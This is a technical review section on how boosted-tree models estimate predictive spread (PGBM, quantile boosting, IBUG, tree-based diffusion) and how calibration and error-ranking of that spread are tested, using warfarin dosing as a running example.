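PGBM (Probabilistic Gradient Boosting Machines) trains a single series of trees to predict the mean. It treats each leaf value as a random variable and stores a variance along with the usual average residual. For example, a leaf with residuals of 7, 8 and 9 has the same average, 8, as a leaf with residuals of −4, 8 and 20, but their standard deviations are 1 and 12.

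A new case falls into one leaf of each tree. PGBM combines the means and variances of those leaves into one mean and one variance, and the user chooses a distribution with that mean and variance. The variance of a sum depends on how its terms are correlated, and successive trees are correlated because each one corrects those before it, so the predicted variance depends partly on the correlation assumed between trees. Brophy and Lowd note that computing the leaf statistics can slow training when the trees have many leaves.

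### Quantile boosting

The $\tau$-quantile of an outcome is the value that it stays below with probability $\tau$. Boosting can predict it directly by minimizing the pinball loss, which for a prediction $q$ and an outcome $y$ is

$$\ell_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q.\end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.95$, the loss is 9.5 for an outcome 10 mg above the prediction and 0.5 for an outcome 10 mg below it. The average loss is lowest when 19 outcomes fall below the prediction for every one above it, which makes the prediction the 95% quantile. One model for the 5% quantile and another for the 95% quantile give a 90% interval, and the width of that interval is the predicted spread.

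This approach assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, so the interval can extend further above the median than below it. It is also robust to outliers, because moving an outcome that is already above the predicted 95% quantile further away doesn't change the gradient. However, the spread doesn't show how extreme the outermost 5% of outcomes are on either side.

With enough quantiles, interpolating between them gives a full distribution. Chapelle, Vayatis and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel gradient boosting for flexible estimation of conditional distributions*, explain that as the grid of quantiles gets denser, minimizing the average pinball loss over it becomes equivalent to minimizing the CRPS. However, training is slow because the standard approach fits a separate tree for each quantile in every round. In their tests, training XGBoost for 128 quantiles took more than 50 times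 as long as for one.

Separate trees can also cause quantile crossing, where predicted quantiles are in the wrong order, such as a 90% quantile above the 95% quantile. In a simulation with 20 quantiles, crossing affected more than half of XGBoost's quantiles. This is a serious problem for a warning signal because it can make the predicted spread far too small or negative. The usual repair replaces the predictions with the closest set of values in the right order, but this doesn't recover the true spread.

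Parallel gradient boosting addresses both problems by fitting one tree per round for all quantiles. It picks a quantile at random, fits a tree to that quantile's gradients, and gives each leaf a separate value for every quantile. Because the quantiles share their splits, they rarely cross, and none crossed in the same simulation. On a dataset of baseball salaries, the method was about as accurate as XGBoost, and running it for dozens of quantiles took little longer than for one.

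Chapelle and colleagues also tested it on ten medical datasets against a random forest method and two other estimators of conditional distributions. It had the best or second-best CRPS on nine. Some differences were tiny. On a COVID dataset, all four methods scored between 0.553 and 0.557. They did not compare it with NGBoost or the other methods in this section.

### IBUG: the spread of similar training cases

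IBUG, which Brophy and Lowd introduced, works with any boosted model that predicts a single number. It uses that prediction as the mean and estimates the variance from similar training cases:

1. For each training case, count the trees in which it lands in the same leaf as the new case. This count is the affinity.
2. Take the $k$ training cases with the highest affinity.
3. Calculate the variance of their actual outcomes.
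4. Adjust the variance with a multiplier or an added constant, chosen on validation data.

Suppose a model with 100 trees predicts a warfarin dose of 31.8 mg a week for a new patient. These are the training patients with the highest affinity:

| Training patient | Trees with a shared leaf | Actual dose (mg/week) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 28 |
| 2 | 77 | 35 |
| 3 | 74 | 24 |
| 4 | 70 | 43 |
| 5 | 66 | 30 |
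| 6 | 41 | 70 |

With $k = 5$, the doses average 32 mg and differ from that by −4, 3, −8, 11 and −2. The squared differences add up to 214, so the variance is 42.8 and the standard deviation is 6.5 mg. If a multiplier of 2.5 works best on the validation data, the variance becomes 107 and the standard deviation 10.3 mg. The same multiplier applies to every patient, so it rescales the variances without changing their order.

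The predicted spread can depend heavily on $k$. Adding the sixth patient, who shares far fewer leaves and needs an unusually high dose, raises the unadjusted standard deviation from 6.5 to 15.4 mg. A small $k$ makes the variance noisy, and a large one includes patients who are not very similar. For each dataset, Brophy and Lowd use validation data to choose one value of $k$, between 3 and 701, for all cases.

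IBUG measures the variance around the neighbours' average, not around the model's prediction. If the model had predicted 40 mg for this patient, the variance would still be 42.8, even though 40 would look too high given the neighbours' doses. The variance leaves out the gap between the prediction and the neighbours' average, which might itself be a useful warning. On unfamiliar inputs IBUG is no better than other boosted models, because a patient far outside the training data gets the same neighbours as one at the edge.

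IBUG lets the user look at the neighbours. A doctor who sees that similar patients needed between 24 and 43 mg may find this easier to judge than a standard deviation. However, prediction is slow because the method has to compare each new case with all the training cases in its leaves. Counting shared leaves in only the earliest trees made prediction 10 to 100 times faster, and the NLL often stayed about the same until only 1–5% of the trees remained.

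### The comparison on 22 datasets

Brophy and Lowd compared IBUG with NGBoost, PGBM and CatBoost on 21 real datasets and one synthetic dataset. They built IBUG on a CatBoost model, used a Normal predictive distribution for every method, and adjusted every method's variances on validation data. For CatBoost, they averaged the variance over several overlapping parts of a single model. They split each dataset into training and test data in ten ways and counted a win or loss only if the difference in CRPS was statistically significant.

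IBUG beat NGBoost on 17 datasets, tied on three and lost on two. Against PGBM, it won on 11, tied on nine and lost on two. It did about as well as CatBoost, winning on nine, tying on five and losing on eight. The table shows the average CRPS on some of the datasets (lower is better).

| Dataset | NGBoost | PGBM | CatBoost | IBUG | IBUG and CatBoost averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 1.177 | 0.292 | 0.281 | 0.276 | 0.255 |
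| Concrete | 3.410 | 1.927 | 1.788 | 1.849 | 1.741 |
| Kin8nm | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Power | 2.105 | 1.531 | 1.473 | 1.542 | 1.471 |
| Superconductor | 2.405 | 0.126 | 0.150 | 0.153 | 0.128 |
| MEPS (medical spending survey) | 5.527 | 6.448 | 6.050 | 6.150 | 6.016 |
| Protein | 5427 | 1.823 | 1.788 | 1.784 | 1.742 |

NGBoost's score on Protein is correct as printed. Its standard error is 5409, almost the same as the average, which happens when one of the ten test sets produces nearly the whole total. A few predictions with an absurd mean or spread would be enough to cause this. The same thing happened on the California housing data, where NGBoost's average CRPS was about $10^{11}$ and the other methods scored around 0.2. Anyone using NGBoost should check for such predictions before setting a threshold.

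The comparison probably exaggerates NGBoost's weakness as a source of warnings. Brophy and Lowd tuned only its number of trees. More importantly, the CRPS depends on the accuracy of the mean as well as the spread, and NGBoost's point predictions were significantly worse than the others', so it could have a worse CRPS and still rank its own errors well. It did best on MEPS and on a dataset of news article shares.

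Averaging the outputs of IBUG and CatBoost worked better than either method alone. The average beat CatBoost on 18 datasets and lost on two, and it beat IBUG on 15 and lost on one. This suggests that the two methods make different mistakes. But some of the gain may come from averaging their predicted means, so the result doesn't show how often they disagree about which cases are risky.

### Diffusion and flow models built from trees

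A more recent approach uses diffusion, a technique from image generators, to generate possible outcomes for each case with boosted trees. During training, the method adds random noise of varying strength to the actual outcomes. The trees learn to undo the noise, given the noisy outcome, the noise level and the case's inputs. To make a prediction, the method starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps until a plausible outcome remains. Repeating this with fresh noise gives a sample of possible outcomes, and the standard deviation of the sample is the predicted spread.

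Flow matching is a faster variant. In its simplest form, it draws a straight line from an actual outcome $y_0$ to a random noise value $z$:

$$y_t = (1-t)\,y_0 + t\,z.$$

The velocity along the line from the outcome $y_0$ to the noise value $z$ is $z - y_0$. If the outcome is 0.5 (in standardized units) and the noise value is −1, the point halfway is −0.25 and the velocity is −1.5. Many lines pass close to any point, and the trees learn their average velocity for cases with similar inputs. A prediction starts at a noise value and follows the learned velocities backwards from $t=1$ to $t=0$.

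Koemen's DiffGBM includes versions of both and extends Treeffuser, an earlier tree-based diffusion method. The table gives his averages for most of the methods he tested. The CRPS skill score is 0 for a model that ignores the inputs and 1 for a perfect forecast. The times cover fitting a model and drawing predictions, and exclude the largest dataset.

| Method | CRPS skill | Error in 90% coverage (points) | Time (seconds) |
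|---|---|---|---|
| DiffGBM, diffusion | 0.725 | 4.9 | 323 |
| DiffGBM, flow matching | 0.707 | 2.9 | 61 |
| Treeffuser | 0.699 | 4.7 | 196 |
| Quantile boosting (LightGBM) | 0.694 | 4.5 | 70 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.685 | 3.6 | 46 |
| IBUG | 0.679 | 5.2 | 4 |
| CatBoost, mean and variance | 0.666 | 8.0 | 2 |
| NGBoost | 0.626 | 11.1 | 8 |

The methods that don't assume a Normal distribution did better here than CatBoost and NGBoost on both accuracy and coverage. The diffusion version of DiffGBM beat Treeffuser on all 11 datasets, but its lead over quantile boosting was not statistically significant when Koemen compared all the methods at once. Quantile boosting is simpler and took about a fifth of the time, so it is probably the better choice for many users.

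Koemen drew 200 outcomes per case. For a Normal distribution, the standard deviation of 200 draws has a random error of about 5%, so cases with nearly equal spreads can swap ranks from one run to the next. With the faster sampler, the flow model also understated the uncertainty of the cases with the widest predicted distributions, which a warning would flag. Its 95% intervals covered only 90.6% of outcomes among these cases. A slower sampler that adds fresh noise at each of 25 steps raised the coverage to 94.4% but worsened the average CRPS.

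### Boosted trees against tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models take the training table and the new case together as input. TabPFN gives a probability for each of many small ranges of the outcome, and TabICL gives a set of quantiles. From either output, the user can calculate a variance or an interval width and treat it like any other predicted spread.

*Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (Izbicki and Rodrigues, 2026) compared three foundation models with many older methods on 39 datasets. The older methods included boosted trees, in the form of quantile boosting with 49 quantiles. The main measure was a proper scoring rule based on the predicted density. With 1,000 cases per dataset, the foundation models had average ranks of 2.1 to 2.6, compared with 9.1 for quantile boosting. A foundation model ranked first on 36 of the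 39 datasets.

This measure is somewhat unfair to quantile boosting, because turning quantiles into a density makes the density rough. Izbicki and Rodrigues point this out for TabICL, and it must apply to boosted quantiles too. But the CRPS doesn't have this problem, and the foundation models also took the top three places by CRPS at every sample size.

At 20,000 cases, a foundation model was still best on 12 of the 16 datasets that were large enough, but the foundation models' lead in average rank was much smaller than with less data. Their calibration was among the best on very small samples but only average with 5,000 cases or more. On a table with 384 inputs and 20,000 cases, both versions of TabPFN ran out of memory on a 16 GB graphics card.

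More data doesn't always favour the older methods, though. In a test on estimating galaxy distances, TabPFN did better with 50,000 training galaxies than any older method did with 500,000. Landsgesell and colleagues also found that the order of the leading models in their own benchmark was stable when they changed the limit on dataset size, although the highest limit they tried was only 8,000 cases.

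The choice of scoring rule affects such rankings. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, illustrate this with two point forecasts. Forecast A is off by 0.1 everywhere, while forecast B is exactly right for about 93% of inputs and off by 2 for the rest. A has the lower average absolute error (0.10 against 0.13) and average squared error (0.01 against 0.27), but a rule that gives less weight to large errors ranks B first. That ranking would be a poor guide where one very bad prediction can do serious harm.

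As of late 2026, foundation models usually give better predictive distributions than boosted trees on tables with up to about 20,000 cases. Boosted trees are still the practical choice for very large or wide tables and for users without a suitable graphics card. It is less clear how the best tree-based methods compare with foundation models, because Koemen did not include foundation models and Izbicki and Rodrigues did not include diffusion with trees.

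### What the different spreads mean

Standard deviations and quantile distances can disagree even if both are exactly right. Suppose 97% of patients like C need a dose close to 32 mg, with a standard deviation of 2 mg, and the other 3% have a rare gene variant and need 82 mg. Doses for patients like D follow a Normal distribution with a mean of 33.5 mg and a standard deviation of 7 mg.

| | Mean dose | Standard deviation | Distance from 5% to 95% quantile |
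|---|---|---|---|
| Patient C | 33.5 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Patient D | 33.5 | 7.0 | 23.0 |

A flag based on the variance would pick C first, and a flag based on the quantile distance would pick D. The variance is the better signal if the main concern is a rare but dangerous error, and the quantile distance is better if moderate errors are already costly. (A model that assumes a Normal distribution would get C's variance roughly right but would badly misrepresent what the risk looks like.)

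Methods can also give different predictive distributions because their trees group cases differently. IBUG and PGBM use trees fitted only to predict the mean, so these trees are unlikely to split on an input that affects only the spread. This could matter in one of the simulations by Chapelle and colleagues, where the outcome has mean $x_1$ and standard deviation $0.25|x_2| + 0.1$, and the other inputs are irrelevant. The true standard deviation is 0.1 when $x_2 = 0$ and 0.6 when $x_2 = 2$.

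A model with separate trees for the spread can learn how the spread depends on $x_2$. IBUG would mostly choose neighbours with similar values of $x_1$ but widely varying values of $x_2$, so it would predict a standard deviation of roughly 0.37 for every case. Both models could predict the mean perfectly, but only the one with separate trees would identify the risky cases. Chapelle and colleagues did not test IBUG, but they found that parallel gradient boosting relied clearly more on $x_2$ than on the irrelevant inputs, while the random forest method did not.

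IBUG's results on the 22 datasets suggest that the inputs that affect the mean often affect the spread as well, so datasets in which they don't may be uncommon. IBUG would be a poor choice for such a dataset.

Landsgesell and colleagues report dispersion, the standard deviation of the predicted standard deviations across test cases. It is zero for a model that gives every case the same spread. They note that high dispersion is desirable only if some cases are harder to predict than others. Even then, two models can have the same dispersion and give their widest distributions to different cases.

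## How to test whether predicted spread tracks actual error

Dispersion shows that a model's predicted spreads differ between cases, but checking whether the wide spreads belong to the bad predictions requires actual outcomes. The tests use cases that the model has not trained on. For each case $i$, they use the predicted standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the error $e_i$, which is the actual outcome minus the predicted mean. The difficulty is that $\sigma_i$ describes how far outcomes would scatter if the same case came up many times, but each case has only one outcome.

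### Correlation, and why it stays well below 1

The obvious test is the correlation between $\sigma$ and the absolute error $|e|$. Rank correlation is the usual choice because a few huge errors can't dominate it. It sorts the cases by $\sigma$ and by $|e|$ and correlates their positions in the two lists:

$$\rho = \text{corr}\big(\text{rank}(\sigma_i),\ \text{rank}(|e_i|)\big).$$

The result is 1 if the orders agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

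Even perfect variances get a modest score. Suppose half the cases have a true standard deviation of 1 and half have 3, the errors are Normal, and the model predicts every $\sigma$ exactly. The average absolute error of a Normal distribution is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma$, or about $0.80\sigma$. The linear correlation then follows in three steps:

- The values of $\sigma$ have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, so the covariance between $\sigma$ and $|e|$ is 0.80.
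- The squared errors average $(1+9)/2 = 5$ and the absolute errors average 1.60, so the variance of $|e|$ is $5 - 1.60^2$, or about 2.45, and its standard deviation is 1.57.
- The correlation is $0.80/(1 \times 1.57)$, or about 0.51.

The rank correlation is also 0.51. Many cases with a wide predicted distribution have outcomes close to their prediction by chance. If we pick one case from each half at random, the case with $\sigma = 1$ has the larger error about one time in five.

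In *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, Pernot (2022) says that a large error should come with a large predicted spread, but a small error can come with a small or large one. When he simulated 1,000 cases with exactly correct uncertainties, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error size was only 0.49.

How high the correlation can go depends on how much the cases differ. If $v$ is the standard deviation of the true spreads divided by their mean, a model that predicts them exactly gets a linear correlation of

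$$\frac{0.80\,v}{\sqrt{v^2+0.36}}$$

when the errors are Normal. This never exceeds 0.80, and for $v = 0.2$ it is only 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 could therefore come from a poor signal or from a perfect signal on cases that are all about equally hard.

### Retention curves and the prediction-rejection ratio

A retention curve shows how much withholding the most uncertain predictions reduces error. It plots the error of the remaining predictions after withholding the 1%, 2%, 3% and so on with the highest $\sigma$. In the example above, withholding the more uncertain half lowers the RMSE from 2.24 for all predictions to 1.00 for the rest.

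The curve has two versions. Pernot averages the error over the predictions that remain, so withholding cases at random gives a roughly flat line. *Shifts* (2021), a benchmark for models facing changed conditions, replaces each withheld prediction with the true outcome and averages over all cases, which imitates a model that hands its difficult cases to a human who is always right. The error then falls in a straight line to zero even if cases are withheld at random, so a falling curve in this version is not evidence that the signal works.

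The prediction-rejection ratio corrects for this by comparing the curve with random order. It also uses an oracle, an imaginary signal that knows the actual errors and withholds the largest first. If $A$ is the area under each curve, the ratio is

$$\text{PRR} = 100 \times \frac{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{spread}}}{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{oracle}}}.$$

This ratio is the error-ranking score that Malinin and colleagues reported, with 0 for random order and 100 for ordering by actual error. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) used it for classification and called uncertainty estimates with a negative score "perverse", because they are higher for accurate predictions than for mistakes. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) applied it to regression, using mean squared error to measure the errors.

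If half the spreads are 1 and half are 3, the areas are 2.5 for random order, 1.5 for the perfect variances and 0.64 for the oracle, so the ratio is $100 \times 1.0/1.86$, or about 54.

The ratio doesn't change if all the errors double, which makes it a purer test of ranking than the area under the retention curve. As *Shifts* acknowledges, a model can improve that area just by being more accurate. But the ratio weights cases by squared error, so one error of 10 counts as much as a hundred errors of 1. On a small test set, the ratio may depend mostly on how two or three cases are ranked.

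*Shifts* proposes another curve for users who only care whether an error is tolerable. The user sets a limit, such as one degree for a temperature forecast, and calls every prediction within it acceptable. For each share of predictions kept, precision $P$ is the fraction of kept predictions that are acceptable, and recall $R$ is the fraction of acceptable predictions that are kept. The curve plots

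$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

This avoids the outlier problem, but an error just over the limit counts the same as a much larger one. *Shifts* also recommends reporting results at the retention rate the user would choose, and it limits rejections to 5% of cases for its own tasks.

### A realistic standard of comparison

The oracle uses the actual errors, including the outcome of each random draw, so no predicted variance can match it. Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, advises strongly against using it to judge variances because it corresponds to a very implausible case in which every error is exactly plus or minus one predicted standard deviation. The oracle curve also depends only on the errors, so it can't show whether the spreads have the right size.

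Pernot replaces it with a probabilistic reference, the curve that we should expect if the predicted spreads were correct:

1. For each test case, draw a random pseudo-error from a Normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_i$.
2. Compute the retention curve for the pseudo-errors, sorted by the same $\sigma_i$.
3. Repeat this about 500 times. The average curve is the reference, and the middle 95% of the curves form a band around it.
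4. Plot the curve for the actual errors and check whether it stays inside the band.

A curve below the band means the spreads are too wide, and a curve above it means they are too narrow. Pernot recommends using the RMSE of the remaining predictions because the reference then doesn't depend on assuming Normal errors, although the band's width still does.

He applied this to a random forest's predictions for 2,040 cases from materials science. The actual curve lay well below the reference, at a total distance of 9.5, whereas chance alone would rarely produce more than 1.1. Dividing every uncertainty by $\sqrt{2}$ reduced the distance to 0.77, within the limit of 0.83 for the rescaled values. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the cases, so a comparison with the oracle would have given the same result before and after.

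However, a spread that barely varies between cases can also pass this test, because its reference is nearly flat.

Pernot's argument also changes how to read a prediction-rejection ratio. The table shows how perfect variances score in four imaginary datasets with Normal errors.

| True standard deviations, all predicted exactly | Linear correlation with absolute error | Prediction-rejection ratio |
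|---|---|---|
| Half 1, half 1.5 | 0.25 | 29 |
| Half 1, half 3 | 0.51 | 54 |
| Half 1, half 10 | 0.64 | 61 |
| 95% of cases 1, 5% of cases 10 | 0.73 | 86 |

The scores on these datasets range from 29 to 86, even though no signal based on the inputs could do better. Malinin and colleagues report scores of 30 to 32 for single models on the Power dataset and 88 to 89 on Yacht. This gap may partly reflect how unevenly the noise is distributed in each dataset, so it does not show that the variances on Power are poor.

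Comparing two signals for the same predictions on the same test set is safe, because the random and oracle areas are then identical. For a single score, it is probably best to compute the ratio for the simulated pseudo-errors as well. If the spreads are correct, the ratio for the actual errors should be close to the ratio for the pseudo-errors. A much lower value suggests that the spreads exaggerate the differences between cases or put them in the wrong places, and a higher value suggests that the spreads understate the differences.

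### The variance of the standardised errors

None of the ranking measures can detect a model whose spreads are all ten times too small. The simplest test of calibration divides each error by its predicted standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{e_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \text{Var}(z) \approx 1.$$

A variance of 4 means that the errors are typically twice as large as predicted, and a variance of 0.25 means that they are half as large. The variance doesn't measure constant bias, though. If the $z_i$ have a variance of 1 but average 1 instead of 0, the model passes even though its predictions are too low on average. The average of $z_i^2$ is the safer choice because it would be 2 in this case instead of 1.

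Comparing the average squared error with the average predicted variance ignores which spread belongs to which error. Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, shows this with 5,000 simulated cases, starting from correct spreads and then distorting them in various ways. Both statistics should be 1.

| Predicted spreads | Variance of errors ÷ average predicted variance | Variance of standardised errors |
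|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Correct values, shuffled between cases | 0.98 | 53.8 |
| Almost the same for all cases, with 10% random variation | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Twice the correct values | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Shuffling the spreads makes them useless as a warning. It doesn't change the ratio of averages, but it makes the variance of the standardised errors enormous because some large errors are now paired with tiny spreads. The almost constant spreads are just as useless, but they pass both tests.

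This can also happen with real data. Pernot examined 257 predicted heats of formation, a chemical property. Their standardised errors had a variance of 1.28 with a standard error of 0.20, which is compatible with 1, but withholding the most uncertain predictions did not reduce the average error of the rest.

The statistic is also sensitive to single cases. In a test set of 1,000, one error of 30 predicted standard deviations adds 0.9 to the variance, so a value near 2 may come from one prediction whose spread is far too small or from spreads that are too narrow everywhere. A plot of the $z_i$ will usually show which is the cause.

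### Comparing predicted and actual error in bins

A stricter test checks calibration separately for low, medium and high spreads. It sorts the cases by $\sigma$ and divides them into $B$ bins of equal size. For each bin $b$, it calculates the root mean variance, $\text{RMV}_b$ (the square root of the average predicted variance), and the actual root mean squared error, $\text{RMSE}_b$. A plot of one against the other is called a reliability diagram, and its points should lie on the diagonal.

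The expected normalised calibration error, or ENCE, summarises the plot in one number:

$$\text{ENCE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\text{RMV}_b-\text{RMSE}_b|}{\text{RMV}_b}.$$

A bin with a predicted spread of 8 mg and an actual error of 10 mg contributes 25%. The measure penalizes overconfidence more than caution, since doubling every correct $\sigma$ gives an ENCE of 50%, while halving it gives 100%.

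If the points on a reliability diagram follow the diagonal over a wide range of spreads, the model is calibrated at each level and ranks groups of cases correctly. This makes the diagram one of the most useful tests of a warning signal. It is much less informative when the spreads cover only a narrow range. In Pernot's simulated set with almost constant spreads, only the bins with the lowest and highest spreads were noticeably off the diagonal.

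The ENCE has no natural pass mark, because even a perfect model scores above zero. A bin of $k$ Normal errors gives an RMSE that is off by about $1/\sqrt{\pi k}$ on average, in relative terms. With $n$ cases in total, a perfectly calibrated model therefore has an ENCE of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{B}{\pi n}}.$$

For the 1,207 test patients in the warfarin study, this comes to about 5% with 10 bins and 9% with 30. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, found the same growth with the square root of the number of bins in simulations. With 5,000 perfectly calibrated cases and 36 bins, the ENCE was 5%. Published values are therefore comparable only if the binning and the size of the test set are the same. (For badly calibrated models the number of bins matters little, because the real discrepancy is much larger than the random one.)

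Pernot calculates the ENCE for several numbers of bins, plots it against $\sqrt{B}$ and extends a straight line back to $\sqrt{B} = 0$. The intercept estimates the miscalibration without the random part. According to *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023), a model passes if the 95% confidence interval of the intercept contains 0, and each bin should have at least 30 cases. On predicted energies for 13,885 molecules from the QM9 dataset, the ENCE was about 5% with 15 bins, but the intercept was 1.9%, which is small but clearly above zero.

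A few extreme errors can distort the ENCE by inflating the RMSE of a single bin. Pernot found that an alternative based on the variance of the standardised errors in each bin, $v_b$, was less sensitive to them:

$$\text{ZVE} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}|\ln v_b|\Big).$$

Its target is 1, and it also grows with the number of bins, so it needs the same correction.

### Interval coverage

The tests so far use variances. In *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026) call such measures variance-based and distinguish them from coverage-based measures, which test prediction intervals or quantiles. The guide comes from an EU-funded project on the optical pulse signals that smartwatches record, which models can use to estimate blood pressure. They point out that converting a variance to an interval, or back, requires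 knowing the distribution, and that people often assume a Normal one. If that assumption is wrong, correct variances can still give intervals with the wrong coverage.

With $[L_i, U_i]$ as the predicted interval for case $i$, the formula for interval coverage is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{L_i \le y_i \le U_i\}.$$

To test several probability levels at once, Harris and colleagues use the coverage calibration error, $\sum_j(\rho_j-p_j)^2$, where $p_j$ is the intended probability that an outcome falls below a quantile and $\rho_j$ is the observed frequency. Its values look deceptively small because the differences are squared, so frequencies that are off by five percentage points at each of nine levels give an error of only 0.0225.

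Coverage measures how many outcomes fall outside the intervals, but not how far outside they fall. It also doesn't measure how much too wide the intervals are once they contain every outcome. Pernot gives an example with two models of the uncertainty in chemical reaction rates. Both had 95% intervals that covered 99.5% of outcomes, but one model's intervals were up to eight times as wide as they should have been, while the other's were at most about twice as wide. The two models also ranked the cases identically, so their retention curves were the same.

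The guide therefore pairs coverage with average interval width, which should be as small as possible for a given coverage. It also lists the CRPS and states that reliable uncertainties give a value close to zero. This is true only when there is little noise, because even an ideal Normal forecast has an average CRPS of about $0.56\sigma$. None of the guide's regression measures directly tests whether predicted uncertainty ranks the errors correctly, so evaluating a warning signal also requires a retention curve or something similar.

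Checking coverage within groups is essential, but imprecise when the groups are small. Pernot calculates that about 200 cases are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that 95% intervals actually cover only 90%, and more than 2,000 to detect a difference of one percentage point. Tests of the variance of standardised errors need similar numbers of cases.

Because only 52 patients were recorded as Black or African American, the warfarin coverage figures for this group are quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 80% for the single margin's 69.2%, and 75% to 93% for NGBoost's 86.5%. The single margin clearly fell short of the target coverage for this group, while NGBoost's intervals may have met it or fallen well short.

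### Calibration across uncertainty levels and across inputs

Harris and colleagues note that if a diagnosis depends on one prediction, the reliability of that prediction's uncertainty matters, not an average over the test set. A single outcome can't show whether the uncertainty is reliable, so in practice the tests have to use groups of predictions, and the result depends on the choice of groups.

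Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguishes two ways of doing it. Consistency is calibration across uncertainty levels, meaning that the standardised errors have the right size among cases with the same predicted spread. Adaptivity is calibration across input features, meaning that they have the right size among cases with the same inputs:

$$\text{consistency: } \langle z^2 \mid \sigma = s\rangle = 1 \text{ for every } s, \qquad \text{adaptivity: } \langle z^2 \mid x\rangle = 1 \text{ for every } x,$$

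where the angle brackets stand for an average. Reliability diagrams, retention curves and the usual form of the ENCE only test consistency.

A model can be consistent without being adaptive. Suppose it predicts a standard deviation of 10 mg for two equally large groups of patients, whose errors have standard deviations of 6 and 12.8 mg. The squared errors average $(36+164)/2 = 100$, which matches the predicted variance, but the predicted spread is much too small for the second group. A rule that flags every prediction with a $\sigma$ above 12 mg would miss everyone in that group.

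Pernot found this pattern in the QM9 predictions. The average of $z^2$ over the molecules was 0.96, close to the target of 1. He then divided the molecules into 100 bins in different ways and counted the bins whose 95% confidence interval for this average contained 1, which should be about 95. The count was 86 when he binned by predicted uncertainty, but only 60 by molecular mass and 62 by the share of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen. Among the lighter molecules, the predicted spreads were about 1.4 times too large.

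The same statistics, including the ENCE, can test adaptivity if the bins are based on an input instead of $\sigma$. The hard part is choosing the inputs. Natural choices would be ancestry, kidney function and hospital for a dosing model, or season and catchment for a river forecast. A model that passes for each input separately can still fail for combinations of inputs, but the groups formed by combining inputs soon become too small to test, since Pernot recommends at least 100 cases per bin for reliable confidence intervals. Binning by the predicted value is a convenient alternative, but it can show spurious patterns if the predictions are correlated with the errors.

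Random groups don't require choosing inputs, but Pernot decided against them because they are unlikely to isolate a local problem. No grouping can test for a kind of case that is missing from the test set. If the warfarin data contained no children, the model could pass every test in this section and still predict far too small a spread for a child.

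## Ensembles of boosted models: separating noise from lack of knowledge

Several warfarin models trained only on adults may predict different doses for a child, even when each model predicts a narrow range. These differences can warn that the predictions are unreliable, because they estimate knowledge uncertainty, which a single model's variance does not include.

### Why one model's variance leaves out missing knowledge

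The predicted variance in a leaf settles at the average squared residual of its training cases, no matter how many there are. If that average is 64 in a leaf with 5,000 patients and in a leaf with 5, the model predicts a standard deviation of 8 mg for both groups, even though the estimate for the larger group is based on far more data.

Small leaves can even lower the predicted variance when it should rise. Suppose a tree predicts the mean of the $n$ training cases in a leaf, and their noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The squared residuals then average $\sigma^2(1-1/n)$, because the mean was fitted to those cases, while the squared error on a new case averages $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$. With two cases in the leaf, the average squared error on a new case is three times the average squared residual. Boosting reduces this effect by taking small steps with many overlapping trees, but it doesn't reverse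 it.

There are no residuals outside the range of the training data, and trees repeat the values of the nearest region there. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a study of hard drives at a storage company, points out that when the calendar year is an input, every later year falls in the same leaf as the last years of training. If drives had been getting less predictable each year, the predicted variance would stop rising where the training data ends.

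Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, show the same flattening on simulated data with an upward trend. To address it, they put a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, in each leaf. The Gaussian process gradually takes over as an input moves away from the leaf's training cases, so the prediction can continue the trend and the interval can widen. They built this for a single tree, not a boosted model.

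### Splitting the variance of an ensemble

Suppose $M$ models each predict a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$ for the same case. One way to draw an outcome from the whole ensemble is to pick a model at random and then draw from its distribution. The average outcome is $\bar\mu$, the average of the means, and the average squared outcome is the average of $\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2$. Subtracting $\bar\mu^2$ gives the variance:

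$$\underbrace{\text{Var}(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M \sigma_m^2}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{knowledge}}.$$

This is the law of total variance. The mean of the variances estimates data uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates knowledge uncertainty. The table applies the law to three models' predictions for two imaginary patients, E and F. Each prediction is a mean and a standard deviation in mg a week.

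| | Patient E | Patient F |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30 ± 9 | 20 ± 5 |
| Model 2 | 32 ± 10 | 32 ± 6 |
| Model 3 | 34 ± 11 | 44 ± 7 |
| Mean of the variances (data) | 100.7 | 36.7 |
| Variance of the means (knowledge) | 2.7 | 96.0 |
| Total variance | 103.3 | 132.7 |
| Total standard deviation | 10.2 | 11.5 |

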